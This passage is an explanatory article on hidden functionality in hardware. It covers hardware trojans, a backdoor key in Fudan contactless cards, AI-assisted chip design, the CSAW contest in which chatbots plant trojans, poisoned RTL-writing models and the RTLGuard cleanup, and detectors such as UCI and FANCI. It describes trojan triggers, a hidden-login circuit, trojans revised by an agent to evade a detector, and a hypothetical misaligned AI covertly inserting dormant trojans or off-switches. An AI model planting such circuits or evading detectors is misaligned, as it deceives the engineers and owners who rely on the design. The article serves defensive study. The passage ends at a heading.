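# Hidden functionality in AI-designed chips, firmware and industrial control systems

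## What hidden functionality is and why testing can miss it

Hidden functionality is behaviour that someone deliberately builds into a device and conceals from the people who own, test or rely on it. It can be in a chip's circuits, in firmware (stored software that directly controls a device's hardware), or in the program of an industrial controller that opens valves and drives motors. Engineers call a malicious change to a chip's circuitry a hardware trojan. Researchers have worked on the problem since at least the 2000s, mostly with a dishonest employee, supplier or factory in mind. AI systems now do part of the design work, which makes them another possible source of hidden functionality.

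The definition excludes bugs, which can be just as dangerous but are not put there on purpose. It also excludes remote access that a manufacturer announces in the contract, say to service a wind turbine, which may be unwelcome but is known to the customer. Debug features are harder to classify. Engineers often build in a way to access a device and diagnose failed units, and some of these features never make it into the manual. MITRE's *CWE-912*, an entry in a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, defines hidden functionality more broadly, as any function that is undocumented, outside the specification and not accessible through obvious commands. This includes hard-coded maintenance accounts and games that programmers leave in as a joke. One of its examples is a device whose start-up code contains special access for failure analysis, which only the designer is supposed to unlock.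 An attacker who extracts and studies the code can use that access to read and write the device's memory. Under the definition used here, a test port that somebody forgot to document is an oversight, but one that the maker locks with a secret key and leaves out of the datasheet is hidden functionality, whatever its purpose.

### From specification to machine

A chip starts as a specification of what it must do. Engineers then write the design as code at the register-transfer level (RTL), which describes what a digital chip does at each tick of its clock. No single person writes all of it. *Bomberman* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2021) puts the work for a chip of the 7-nanometre generation at 500 engineering years, and cites an estimate that a typical system-on-chip contains more than 90 pre-designed blocks of the kind that chip companies buy from one another. Anyone who writes or sells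 a piece of this code can add hidden functions to it. *Tamper Evident Microprocessors* (Waksman and Sethumadhavan, 2010) notes that changing a few lines is enough to make a memory system send a copy of the data it receives to a second address. A designer can also prepare for such a change in the specification, by reserving bits for functions that the chip does not need.

Software next translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them, much as a compiler translates a program. *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (2026) describes how the tools restructure logic and share resources, so that one trojan in the code may correspond to many different arrangements of gates. A reviewer who would notice a suspicious line of RTL may therefore see nothing unusual in the netlist. Other tools then place the gates, route the wires and write the layout,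 the geometric blueprint that goes to the foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. *Detecting Hardware Trojans in Microprocessors via Hardware Error Correction Code-based Modules* (2025) lists where a trojan could be introduced during this process: suppliers of ready-made blocks, employees, the design tools, the makers of the masks that carry the layout's pattern, and the foundry.

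Most buyers get a chip only after it has been designed and made. According to a 2022 report cited in *COVERT* (Hasan, Paria and colleagues, 2026), around 98% of the microelectronic components in defence applications are off-the-shelf parts. Their buyers get a datasheet and a list of instructions, but they have neither the design nor a chip they know to be clean, and most detection methods need at least one of the two.

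The chip then needs firmware, which the device maker writes and can usually update after the sale. An update can therefore add a hidden function, and a later one can remove it. There is no general way to repair circuitry like this, so an owner who wants to remove a hidden function from it may have to replace the chip.

Industrial plants add one more layer, the programmable logic controller (PLC). This small computer reads its sensors, runs its program, sets its outputs and repeats the cycle for as long as the plant operates. Plant engineers or contractors write the program, often in ladder logic, a language that looks like a wiring diagram. *Detecting Ladder Logic Bombs in IEC 61131-3 PLC Programs using ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) lists three ways an outsider or a disloyal insider could change the program: through the engineer's workstation, a tampered project file, or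 the supply chain. The added code is ordinary control code, in the same language as the rest of the program.

### Trigger, payload and the limits of testing

A malicious function that was always active would probably turn up in the first round of tests. Its author therefore gives it a trigger, the condition that activates it, and a payload, the action it then performs. The payload might leak an encryption key, give an ordinary program administrator privileges, or show a plant operator a false sensor reading. Until the trigger fires, the device does what its specification requires.

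Suppose the trigger is a single 64-bit number. A small circuit compares every value that passes along one of the chip's internal connections with a stored constant, and does nothing unless the two are equal. There are 2^64 possible values, or about 1.84 × 10^19. A tester who could try a billion of them every second would need about 585 years to try them all, and on average would find the right one after about 290 years. Waksman and Sethumadhavan describe a trigger that requires a particular value at a particular memory address, both 64-bit numbers. Trying every pair at the same rate would take about 10^22 years.

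Real testing is far slower than a billion tries a second because engineers check most of a design in simulation, before any chip exists. A typical simulation runs for millions of clock cycles. Ten million random values would have about a one in 1.8 trillion chance of hitting a particular 64-bit trigger.

A trigger can also be a timer. Waksman and Sethumadhavan calculate that a 40-bit counter takes roughly 18 minutes to fill up at a clock rate of one gigahertz. A simulation of ten million cycles covers only a hundredth of a second of the chip's operation, so it would end long before the timer went off, and each extra bit in the counter doubles the wait. Timers suit an attacker who will never have access to the device again, because nobody has to send anything to set them off. A value trigger gives the attacker more control over the timing but requires some way to deliver the value.

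Faster computers would help only a little with this, because engineers derive ordinary tests from the specification. For each required behaviour, they supply an input and compare the output with the expected result. A function that nobody asked for isn't in the specification, so they don't write a test for it. Similarly, checking that a lock opens with its own key doesn't show whether another key also opens it. Dantas and colleagues observe that a malicious addition to a PLC passes the tests run before a plant starts up, because its author chooses a trigger that normal operation doesn't activate.

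As a partial remedy, MITRE recommends recording which parts of the code the tests exercise and then reading the rest closely. This narrows the search, but a trojan consists of the same building blocks as legitimate circuitry, and legitimate designs also contain parts that rarely run, such as those that handle errors. Close reading can also miss hidden functionality. Waksman and Sethumadhavan cite an industry roadmap's estimate that between five and nine accidental bugs per 100,000 lines of code would escape the usual audits. They reason that reviewers who miss accidental bugs will also miss some of what a skilled colleague deliberately hides.

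### Insertion before the factory and inside it

Much of the early research dealt with fabrication-time insertion, in which someone at the foundry alters a clean design while making the chip. Few companies can avoid this risk, since *T-TER* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) counted only three firms in the world able to make chips of the 10- and 7-nanometre generations. *T-TER* also shows the constraints on such an attacker, who has only the chip's geometry, not the readable code, and must find empty space in the layout, run a wire to a part of the circuit that matters, and finish before the customer notices a delay. But the space needed can be very small. A2, a trojan that researchers built as a demonstration, needs only two extra cells, one of them a capacitor. Measurements of a chip's power draw or timing can reveal only additions that stand out from the normal variation between chips,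 and they often require comparison with a golden reference, a design or chip known to be clean. The customer can at least compare the silicon with the blueprint it sent, though this takes a good deal of microscopy.

When a hidden function is inserted at design time, it is already in the blueprint. *Bomberman* notes that the chip will then be compromised even if everyone involved in the later steps is honest. A comparison of the silicon with the layout would find a perfect match, and every chip in the batch would contain the same addition. Waksman and Sethumadhavan point out that methods for catching a dishonest foundry rely on a trusted description of the design, which isn't available when the designer is dishonest.

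An AI that writes RTL or arranges gates and wires works on the chip's design, not its manufacture. Anything it adds goes into the file that everyone downstream treats as correct, so there is no golden reference (a trusted version of the design) to compare its work against unless somebody else has designed the same chip independently.

Specialists do not all agree that trojans inserted during design are harder to detect than those inserted at the foundry. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) says that careful analysis of the netlist or layout can uncover design-stage trojans, and that foundry trojans are much more difficult to find, partly because a foundry may alter only some of the chips in a batch. *Information Flow Tracking Methods for Protecting Cyber-Physical Systems against Hardware Trojans* (2023) considers the attacker's side and says that earlier insertion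 makes an attack cheaper and its effects wider. The two views are compatible. A design file is more complete and easier to read than a finished chip, but an inspector who has no clean version for comparison must recognise a malicious circuit on sight.

How well anyone can do that seems to depend heavily on the circuit's size. *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* reports near-perfect detection without a golden chip on circuits from a public contest. In *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025) planted trojan-like patterns in industrial-scale netlists, which can have millions of connections, and representative machine-learning detectors failed to find them. The patterns imitate the statistical footprint of trojans but do no harm, so the result is a stress test of the detectors and is weak evidence of how often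 real trojans escape detection. Still, "careful analysis" of a commercial processor is a much larger task than the phrase suggests.

### A secret key in contactless cards

Hidden functions reach products on sale. *MIFARE Classic* (Teuwen, 2024) examines one such product, the FM11RF08S, a contactless card chip that Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics released in 2020. The chip is compatible with NXP's widely used MIFARE Classic card design, and it had a good reputation because it withstood every known attack that needs only the card.

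Teuwen, who works for the security company Quarkslab, sent the chip every possible command value to see which ones it would respond to. Before a login it should accept two authentication commands, one for each of the two keys that protect a section of the card, but it responded to sixteen. Some of the extra commands failed with both of the keys he had set, which suggested that there was another key. He guessed that this key might be the same in every section, applied an attack he had just developed for keys that occur more than once, and found the key two minutes later. It worked on every FM11RF08S he could test. It let him read data that the card's settings marked as unreadable, and it also let him recover the owner's keys. Recovering 32 random keys took about 17 minutes.

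The chip had been on sale for about four years by then. Its predecessor, the FM11RF08, has a similar backdoor with a different key, and was on Fudan's website in November 2007, almost 17 years before the discovery. That older key also opens cards that NXP made between 1998 and 2001 and an Infineon chip that may date back to 1996. Quarkslab (2024) later reported a third key, for another Fudan chip. Teuwen found Fudan's cards in hotels in the United States, Europe and India, and suspects that many businesses using them do not know who made the chips.

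A login command with its own key is almost certainly deliberate. Its purpose is less clear. A factory might want such access for testing, and Teuwen leaves open why cards from three manufacturers share a key. The design also happened to make the discovery easier. There were few enough commands to try them all, the chip reacted visibly to the extra ones, and its encryption was weak. Guessing the 48-bit key blindly, at the roughly 150 tries a second that Teuwen's card reader achieved in a related test, would have taken about 60,000 years.

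### The concern about a misaligned AI

Presumably somebody at the card makers knew about the key. If a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and owners did not intend, hid something similar, possibly nobody would know. While writing part of a chip or control program, it could insert a dormant trojan, a covert channel (a route for passing information that the designers did not intend or do not monitor), or an off-switch that works in every test and fails when someone needs it. So far this is an extrapolation from what human insiders can do, and how much it matters depends on how much of the design work AI does, which is already more than drafting snippets of code. But it undercuts a safeguard that the older research took for granted. Waksman and Sethumadhavan assume that only one of a processor's many teams is corrupt at a time, so that the parts built by honest teams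 can expose the part built by the corrupt one. They thought this reasonable because a recent chip had taken more than 200 engineers in eight units, and bribing them all would be hard. The assumption no longer holds if copies of one model write all the units and the tests.

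## Chips designed with AI, and a contest to plant trojans with chatbots

The first hardware designed with a large language model reached tape-out, the point at which a finished layout goes to the foundry, in 2023, according to *Large Language Models and Attention-Based AI for Hardware Design and Security* (Ghimire, Mirfasihi and colleagues, 2025). People still had to intervene a great deal because the models of the time could not produce a complete design without errors. Ghimire and colleagues counted 21 research papers in the area in 2023 and about 250 in 2025. By the end of 2026, companies were also using AI to help design commercial chips, though they differ in how much of the work they leave to it.

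### How much of the work AI does

OpenAI has given the most detail about its own case. It developed Jalapeño, a chip for inference (running trained AI models), with the chip company Broadcom. OpenAI (2026) announced the chip in June and said it took nine months to go from initial design to tape-out. OpenAI's models sped up parts of the design and optimisation, while Broadcom handled the silicon implementation. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, give a figure of about 16 months, counting from when the first team members were hired. Both are short for a chip of this kind.

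AI did only part of the design work on OpenAI's Jalapeño chip. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) lists three contributions: exploring possible implementations, shortening the cycles of design, measurement and verification, and optimising the arithmetic circuits. According to figures that OpenAI gave Shan and colleagues, AI assistance made one type of calculating unit 8% smaller and another 10% smaller. *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026) summarises how Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the method to Business Insider. The model received components that engineers had already optimised and used a lot of computing power to search for better versions. Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations* quotes him as saying that human designers could have come up with all of the results. OpenAI's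 experts later recognised ideas from their own lists among the results, about 20 of which would have taken them another month to reach.

So people reviewed and understood at least some of the AI's changes. They also had an original to compare them with. If a model shrinks a block that engineers wrote, the engineers' version can serve as a golden reference, and chip companies have software that can prove the two versions behave identically. This comparison is routine in the industry, though neither of OpenAI's announcements mentions it. It would be less useful if the AI had also written the first version. The AI also had some part in verification, so OpenAI's checks on it were not wholly independent.

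Shan and colleagues visited OpenAI's laboratory, watched the Jalapeño chip run benchmarks, and report that a revised version is already at the factory. OpenAI planned to start using the chip in its own data centres by the end of 2026, and Shan and colleagues expect production to grow gradually over 2027.

AI seems to work more independently on the software that runs on the chip. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, writes the chip's kernels, the low-level programs that do the heavy calculation. Some are around 3,000 lines long. Engineers took part in the early work, but Shan and colleagues report that Codex later produced working kernels without intervention from OpenAI's kernel team. Automatic checks confirm that the results are correct, but like ordinary chip tests, they can miss a dormant function.

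Synopsys, one of the main suppliers of chip design software, offers its customers more autonomy than this. Downing (2026) reported in September, in *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*, that the Autopilot platform has seven specialised agents, which work alongside a customer's own models, data and agents. The company's new AgentEngineer platform is due for general release by the end of 2026. Any chips will come from Synopsys's customers, and each customer will presumably decide how closely its engineers review the agents' work. But if many chip companies rely on the same few agents, a hidden function that one agent tends to insert could appear in competing products at the same time. A buyer who uses two chip suppliers for safety might then get the same hidden function from both.

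AI had the largest role in Frostbite, a new processor architecture that a startup's agents designed from scratch. Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* that Frostbite has 4.59 times the performance per watt of an in-order core, a simple processor that carries out instructions strictly in sequence. On the 15 workloads without AI tuning, the ratio is 3.83. These figures come from tests done before any chip has been made. They measure speed and power use, so a small dormant circuit in the design would hardly change them.

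A benchmark from October 2026 gives some idea of how well agents can design chips without help. Nvidia and ChipAgents, a startup that automates chip design, tested different models. The best agent ran on Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and scored only 16.6%, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*. Earlier tests had produced much higher scores. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri, 2026) reviews one study in which models passed between 83% and 88% of simulation tests when they wrote in Verilog, the most common language for RTL. But it also reviews evidence that nearly all of a standard benchmark had leaked into the training data of most commercial models, which can then score well from memory, a problem that a new test avoids, at least at first.

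The low score is not very reassuring. The benchmark measures whether an agent can do difficult design work, but a trojan may need only a few extra lines in someone else's working design, so a mediocre chip designer could still be good enough to add one.

### The AI Hardware Attack Challenge

Since 2023, New York University (NYU) has run the AI Hardware Attack Challenge, in which teams use generative AI to help put trojans into chip designs. The contest is part of CSAW, a yearly student-run cybersecurity event. According to CSAW's *AI Hardware Attack Challenge*, teams in the first year chose an open-source design and had to automate the insertion of a vulnerability. The altered design still had to run in simulation and be convertible into gates, and teams had to show that their attack worked. They also had to submit every prompt and response. Judges gave more credit for popular designs, severe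 flaws, flaws that were hard to notice, and having the AI do more of the work. Teams earned extra points for getting past existing security scanners or tests.

Jason Blocklove, Hammond Pearce and Ramesh Karri, who are or were at NYU's engineering school, Tandon, studied two years of entries. The school describes their findings on a profile page, *Hammond Pearce*. The targets included processors based on RISC-V, an open instruction set, and cryptographic accelerators, circuits that speed up encryption. Teams produced backdoors that gave unauthorised access to memory, mechanisms that leaked encryption keys, and logic that crashed the system under particular conditions. The most effective entries were automated tools that examined a design, picked a place for the trojan, then wrote and inserted it with very little human involvement. Other teams used a chatbot mainly to understand the design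 and find a weak spot, and then wrote fairly simple malicious code.

Two of the entries came from undergraduates who had known very little about chip design or security. Both entries introduced vulnerabilities that standard scoring systems rate as medium to high severity. Previously, someone with no hardware training would have needed a long time to learn to read a processor's code before they could alter it usefully. The AI evidently spared the students much of that learning.

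This result has limits. A severity score reflects how much damage an attacker could do with a flaw, not how hard the flaw is for a defender to find. The contest also started from public designs, so anyone could find the added lines by comparing a team's version with the original. A company whose supplier writes a block from scratch has no original to compare it with. The entrants were also trying to make a trojan, worked on it for weeks, and could discard failed attempts.

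Later rounds left less of the work to people. In 2025 the first task was to add trojans, at three levels of difficulty, to a circuit for AES, a widely used encryption standard. CSAW's *AI Hardware Attack* (2025) listed possible further tasks, such as changing security checks so that an infected block passes them. A team from the Indian Institute of Technology in Kanpur won. The rules in CSAW's *AI Hardware Attack Challenge* (2026) forbid people to write any of the trojan's hardware. Teams also received a configuration file instead of the readable source code provided earlier, and had to work out what the design did before altering it. The file was for a teaching board with a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits users can rearrange after manufacture. IEEE HOST (2026) ran a separate contest at a hardware security conference, where teams also had to make all their trojans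 with generative AI and then look for each other's.

AI-written trojans can also be hard for automated tools to find. Knechtel and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent kept revising its trojans in response to a detector's scores, and 83% of them eventually got past it. The result applies to one detector, and AI can also be used to look for trojans, but it suggests that a detector's good score on a fixed set of old examples is weak evidence that it will catch trojans revised to evade it.

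### Design models that someone has poisoned

An engineer can also get a trojan without asking for one if somebody has tampered with the model. Models that write RTL learn from examples, many from public code collections. An attacker who can add examples to the training data, or who supplies the finished model, can teach it to write malicious circuits in response to certain requests. Knechtel and colleagues cite RTL-Breaker, a study in which an uncommon word in the request made the model write a trojan, or sometimes just a worse circuit, such as a slow adder in place of a fast one.

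Such an attack has two triggers. The first, in the engineer's request, makes the model write the trojan. The second, in the finished chip, activates the trojan, perhaps years later. Ordinary requests are as unlikely to set off the first trigger as ordinary tests are to set off the second.

*RTLGuard* (Rezakhani, Azar and Kamali, 2026) explains why a chip company might use a model of doubtful origin. Many companies do not want to send confidential designs to a model in someone else's data centre. Training their own from scratch is expensive, and there isn't much good RTL to train on. So they may download a small model that a third party has adapted for hardware design and run it themselves, without a full record of how it was trained.

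RTLGuard, published in August 2026, is a method for cleaning such a model. Its user doesn't need to know what the trigger is or to have the poisoned data. They need a small model they trust, the teacher, and a few thousand clean pairs of specifications and code. The teacher first learns from the clean pairs and then stays fixed. Next, the suspect model trains on clean pairs too, and the procedure adjusts a small set of added parameters to reduce a combined error:

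L = 1.0 × L_CE + 0.9 × L_KD + 0.03 × L_FA

L_CE is large when the suspect model gives a low probability to the trusted code. L_KD measures how much the suspect model's probabilities for each next piece of code differ from the teacher's. L_FA measures the distance between the two models' internal representations, after a conversion that allows for their different sizes. Training the suspect model to match the teacher is meant to bring it back towards normal behaviour, including in ways that the clean examples alone would not. After one pass through the data, the user discards the teacher.

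To test this, Rezakhani and colleagues poisoned four models. They had an openly available language model write trojans into 5,000 clean designs. The trojans changed the circuit's function, leaked information, blocked service or slowed the chip down. The final training set had 8,000 infected samples and 2,000 clean ones. They gave each model 100 requests meant to set off the attack, and had another language model judge whether the resulting code contained a trojan. The table shows the results with whichever teacher worked best. "Tasks solved" is the share of ordinary design problems that a model got right on its first attempt.

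| Model | Tasks solved, original | Tasks solved, poisoned | Tasks solved, cleaned | Trojan rate, poisoned | Trojan rate, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32% | 19% | 46% | 91% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 42% | 18% | 44% | 94% | 18% |
| CodeV-R1 | 57% | 29% | 31% | 68% | 16% |
| Code Llama-13B | 36% | 21% | 40% | 93% | 18% |

The trojan rate falls sharply, but it is still high for a chip company. Suppose a cleaned model has an independent 16% chance of writing a trojan each time a request triggers the attack. After ten such requests, the probability of at least one trojan is 1 − 0.84^10, or about 83%. A different way of adding the adjustable parameters lowered the first model's rate to 9%, which still gives a probability of about 61% over ten requests. Trojans that change a circuit's function were the hardest to remove.

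Much of the improvement came from the clean data. The first term alone, with no teacher, cut the first model's trojan rate from 91% to 30%. CodeV-R1, originally the best designer of the four, never recovered most of the ability it lost to the poisoning, so a company that cared about quality would probably discard it.

The experiment may also have been easier than a real case. Four fifths of the poisoned training data was malicious, and the models became so much worse at ordinary tasks that a customer might have noticed. An attacker who wanted to sell the model would try to avoid this, and cleaning might work better or worse on a subtler poisoning. The measurements are also a little uncertain. Rezakhani and colleagues checked the judge's decisions by hand for one of the models and agreed with over 90% of them, but they do not give a trojan rate for the models before poisoning, which would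 have shown how many of the 16% or so of trojans remaining after cleaning are false alarms.

If the worry is a misaligned AI and not a dishonest supplier, a bigger difficulty is finding a teacher model that someone has good reason to trust. A company can train a small one on a few thousand examples that its own staff have checked. Nobody can do the same for the large general-purpose models behind the newest design agents, and training such a model with a small teacher might reduce its abilities towards the teacher's level, as seems to have happened to CodeV-R1.

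### What models have done unasked

In all of these experiments, a person wanted the model to produce trojans. The students asked chatbots for them. Rezakhani and colleagues instructed a model to write thousands that would preserve the design's normal behaviour until a rare condition occurred, and a manual check of a sample confirmed that they were varied and met this requirement. It's fairly clear that models can write trojans when told to, including models well behind the best ones of late 2026. A poisoned model writes them for an engineer who hasn't asked for them, but only because someone else trained it to.

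No one has publicly shown a deployed design model adding a hidden function without being told to. Blocklove describes the field as getting ahead of "problems that don't exist in the real world yet". The lack of known cases is some evidence that this behavior is rare or absent, but it isn't very strong, since few people have looked and the backdoor key in Fudan's contactless cards went unnoticed for years.

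A model that is able to plant a trojan might still not do so. It would need a goal that the hidden function serves and some expectation that the design will reach production without an engineer rewriting that part. Unless the trojan works by a timer or reacts to something that happens anyway, the model, or a later copy of it, would also have to know the trigger and be able to deliver it. A copy working on another project with no memory of the first might not know the trigger. It could perhaps find the trigger in the design files, or choose the same one again because it is the same model, but both possibilities are speculative.

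The contest's organisers required complete records of what each team asked the AI and what it answered. A chip company can take the same precaution with its own AI agents with little effort. If a suspicious circuit were found, the records would let an investigator establish whether anyone had asked for it and, if so, who. The records alone wouldn't be enough to find the circuit.

### Working circuits that nobody can explain

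Reviewers can only notice that part of a design has no purpose if they know what the other parts are for. That was very difficult to work out for the circuit that Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, described in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996). Thompson wanted an FPGA to tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one, using only a 10-by-10 corner of its cells and no clock. Instead of designing the circuit himself, he had a computer generate 50 random configurations, load each onto the real chip and measure how well it separated the tones. The better ones became the parents of the next 50, with some random changes. After a few thousand generations, the chip did the task almost perfectly.

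Thompson then fixed cells at constant values to find out which mattered. Most made no difference. But a few cells with no wired connection to the output did matter, apparently because they affected their neighbours through some physical property of the chip that digital designers normally ignore. The circuit also worked less well in another part of the same chip, or at temperatures outside a range of about ten degrees. Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later explained much of how it worked, though not all.

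Some recent radio chips are similarly hard to interpret. In 2024 a team led by Kaushik Sengupta at Princeton University used a neural network to predict how patterned pieces of metal on a chip affect high-frequency signals. An automatic search then looked for patterns with the desired effect. Engineers usually build these parts from familiar shapes, but the search produced irregular patterns that look almost random. The team had chips made with these patterns, and they worked, though Sengupta has acknowledged that people can't really understand the patterns.

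Neither case involves hidden functionality, because nobody intended anything beyond the stated task. The radio structures are also unlikely to contain any. A piece of metal has no memory, so it cannot count clock cycles or wait for a password, and engineers can simulate or measure its response at every frequency they care about. Digital circuits can count cycles and wait for passwords, but their designers follow rules, such as using a common clock and a fixed set of standard cells, that largely rule out the physical side effects that Thompson's circuit depended on. An AI that writes RTL normally works within the same rules. Its code may be long and odd, but each line has a definite meaning, and OpenAI's engineers had no trouble recognising the optimisations in Jalapeño.

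Opacity would become a problem if an AI's digital designs were so large or unusual that engineers could no longer tell what each part did. They could still disable one part at a time, roughly as Thompson did, and see whether the tests fail. This would show which parts are needed to pass the tests. But the other parts could include both error handling and a dormant trojan, and an engineer who could not explain either would not know which to remove.

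## A processor with a hidden login, and the tools built to find such circuits

Engineers understand an ordinary processor much better than Thompson's evolved circuit and can usually say what each block is for, but a processor is large enough to hide a powerful function in a tiny fraction of its logic. In *Designing and Implementing Malicious Hardware* (2008), King, Tucek and colleagues at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign added a small circuit to a processor with public source code and used it to log in to the computer without knowing its password.

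### The hidden login

The processor was the Leon3, an open-source design that can run a full Linux system. The Illinois group edited its RTL and loaded the result onto an FPGA board. The hidden login added 1,341 logic gates to the original 1,787,958, an increase of about 0.08%, and 117 lines of code to the original 11,195. The altered processor ran at the same clock speed as before.

To use the login, an attacker sends the computer an unsolicited network packet. The operating system has to read the packet to check it for damage, then discards it as usual. As the bytes pass through the processor during this check, the hidden circuit compares them with a fixed sequence. If they match, it copies the rest of the packet into a reserved part of the cache, the small, fast memory inside the processor. The copied bytes are a program, which the processor then runs in a hidden mode with full privileges.

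When someone tries to log in to any account, including the administrator's, with the password "letmein", the hidden program changes the result of the password check from false to true. After the login, the program removes itself and frees the cache.

Security software on the computer could not detect any of this. An antivirus program relies on the processor to read memory, and here the processor itself was compromised. The hidden program also stayed in the reserved cache, so it did not appear in main memory and caused almost no traffic outside the chip.

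The hidden mode's one side effect was to slow other programs by leaving them less cache. King and colleagues measured this with five ordinary workloads. With the hidden mode on all the time, the workloads took 13.0% longer on average than on the clean processor, which an attentive owner might notice. With a program that removed itself after the login, the slowdown was 1.34%. Most of that came from the later theft of a password file, since an attacker who stole the same file on a clean processor, using the real password, caused a slowdown of 1.32%.

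An earlier trojan from IBM used 406 gates and could leak only one kind of encryption key. The Illinois group used about three times as many gates to build a circuit that would run any program the attacker sent, so the payload itself was not in the chip. In simulation, they also used the circuit to steal other users' passwords. An inspector who found the 1,341 gates would know that someone could load hidden software, but not what the software was for. Whoever added the gates might not have decided that yet.

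Ordinary testing had little chance of finding the circuit. King and colleagues calculate that even a modest processor with its caches has at least 2^655,872 possible states, and the attacker can make the trigger as long as they like.

### Logic that does nothing during the tests

Two years later Samuel King and several colleagues published a method for finding such circuits, called unused circuit identification (UCI), in *Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base* (Hicks, Finnicum et al., 2010). They reason that a trojan's author has to keep it from changing any output during testing, so UCI looks for logic in the design that made no difference in any test. UCI works on the RTL or the netlist.

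Listing the lines of code that the tests never ran, much as MITRE recommends, can miss a hidden circuit, as a small example from Hicks and colleagues shows. A circuit has two data inputs, Good and Attack, and two control bits. The first control bit decides which input goes to an intermediate signal, X, and the second does the same for another signal, Y. The output copies either X or Y, and it equals Attack only when both control bits are 1. Tests with the control bits at 00, 01 and 10 run every line of the code, and the output is Good each time.

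UCI starts by listing every pair of signals in which data can flow from the first to the second, directly or through other signals. This circuit has eight such pairs. UCI then runs the tests in simulation and compares the two signals in each pair at every clock cycle. If they ever differ, the logic between them has had some effect, and UCI removes the pair from the list.

| Control bits | X | Y | Output | Pairs removed | Pairs left |
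|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | Good | Good | Good | Attack–X, Attack–Y, Attack–Output | 5 |
| 01 | Good | Attack | Good | Good–Y, Y–Output | 3 |
| 10 | Attack | Good | Good | Good–X, X–Output | 1 |

The pair left at the end is Good–Output. Output equaled Good in every test, so a plain wire between them would have given the same results. Everything between them, including the route to Attack, is suspicious.

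To test UCI, Hicks and colleagues put three trojans, one at a time, into the central part of the Leon3. One gave an ordinary program the operating system's privileges, one redirected memory accesses, and the third was the trigger of the hidden-login circuit. They ran the tests that come with the Leon3, then the official compatibility tests for its instruction set, then five of their own. The table shows how many pairs UCI still flagged after each stage.

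| Tests run so far | Legitimate pairs flagged | Privilege trojan | Memory trojan | Login trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 3,044 | 2 | 54 | 8 |
| Leon3's own | 102 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Compatibility tests added | 86 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Five further tests added | 38 | 1 | 8 | 1 |

UCI caught all three trojans but also raised 38 false alarms each time, a false positive rate of about 1.2%. An engineer could read through 38 alarms, but they came from only one part of a fairly simple processor. At the same rate, a design with three million pairs would produce about 37,000. Many of the 38 concerned the switch between ordinary programs and the operating system, which the tests may have covered poorly. That is also an obvious place to put a trojan that steals privileges, so a reviewer could not safely skip those alarms.

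Hicks and colleagues built a system, BlueChip, that doesn't require anyone to read the suspicious logic. It replaces each suspicious piece with a wire and adds a check for cases where the original logic would have given a different value. In those cases, software carries out the instruction in another way. If harmless logic is flagged by mistake, the processor runs slightly slower but still works. The average slowdown was under 2%. BlueChip blocked all three attacks, though the computer froze after an attempt to use the memory trojan.

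The detector was tested on only three trojans, and some of the people who developed it had also built the original attack. By the end, two of the three trojans had only one flagged pair left, so the detector caught them narrowly.

UCI also depends on honest tests. Hicks and colleagues assume that a separate team, which a rogue designer can't corrupt, checks the finished design. They point out that a dishonest test could let a trojan through by accepting a wrong result. This is a serious weakness if the same AI writes the design and the tests. A partial remedy is to check the tests against software written from the processor's public specification, which gives the correct result of each instruction. Hicks and colleagues did this with 1,759 lines of software that took about a week to write, so one trusted engineer could do the same for a processor of this kind. It would be harder for a chip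 without a short public specification.

### Inputs that almost never matter

In 2013, Adam Waksman, Matthew Suozzo and Simha Sethumadhavan of Columbia University published FANCI (Functional Analysis for Nearly-Unused Circuit Identification), a tool that examines a circuit's logic instead of relying on tests. For each input, it computes a control value, which is the share of input combinations in which changing that input alone changes the output.

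A simple trigger might use a comparator that outputs 1 when a 32-bit number equals a stored constant. Changing one bit of the number affects the output only if the other 31 bits match the constant. Those 31 bits can take 2^31 combinations of values, and only one matches, so each of the 32 bits has a control value of 2^−31, or about one in 2.1 billion. An XOR gate is at the other extreme. It outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, so changing either input always changes the output, and both control values are 1.

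An ordinary adder also has large control values, but not everywhere. Changing one of the two input bits in a column always changes that column's digit of the sum, so the control value is 1. A bit one column to the right affects the digit only through the carry, so its control value is 1/2, and the value halves with each further column. In a 32-bit adder, the lowest bits have a control value of 2^−31 over the top digit of the sum, the same as in the comparator.

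A single small control value is therefore not enough to mark a circuit as suspicious. FANCI combines the control values of all the inputs that feed a wire, for example by taking their mean. The mean over all 64 input bits is about 1/16 for the top digit of the adder but still 2^−31 for the comparator. FANCI also measures how close a wire is to being constant. In a timer with a 40-bit counter, the wire that sets off the payload is on in only one of about 1.1 trillion counter states, so FANCI would flag it without waiting for the timer.

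Testing every combination of 64 inputs would take far too long, so FANCI estimates the control value from a fixed number of them. With 10,000 random combinations, it would almost certainly find none in which a given bit of the comparator mattered, and so estimate the control value as zero. This error is harmless because an input that never matters is at least as suspicious as one that matters once in two billion cases.

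The user has to choose the threshold below which FANCI flags a circuit. According to *Validation of Hardware Security and Trust* (2018), a survey of detection methods, FANCI can miss trojans if the threshold is low and flags many harmless circuits if it is high. Legitimate designs also contain comparators, so the circuits FANCI lists rarely matter, and a person still has to work out why each one is there.

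### A contest against FANCI

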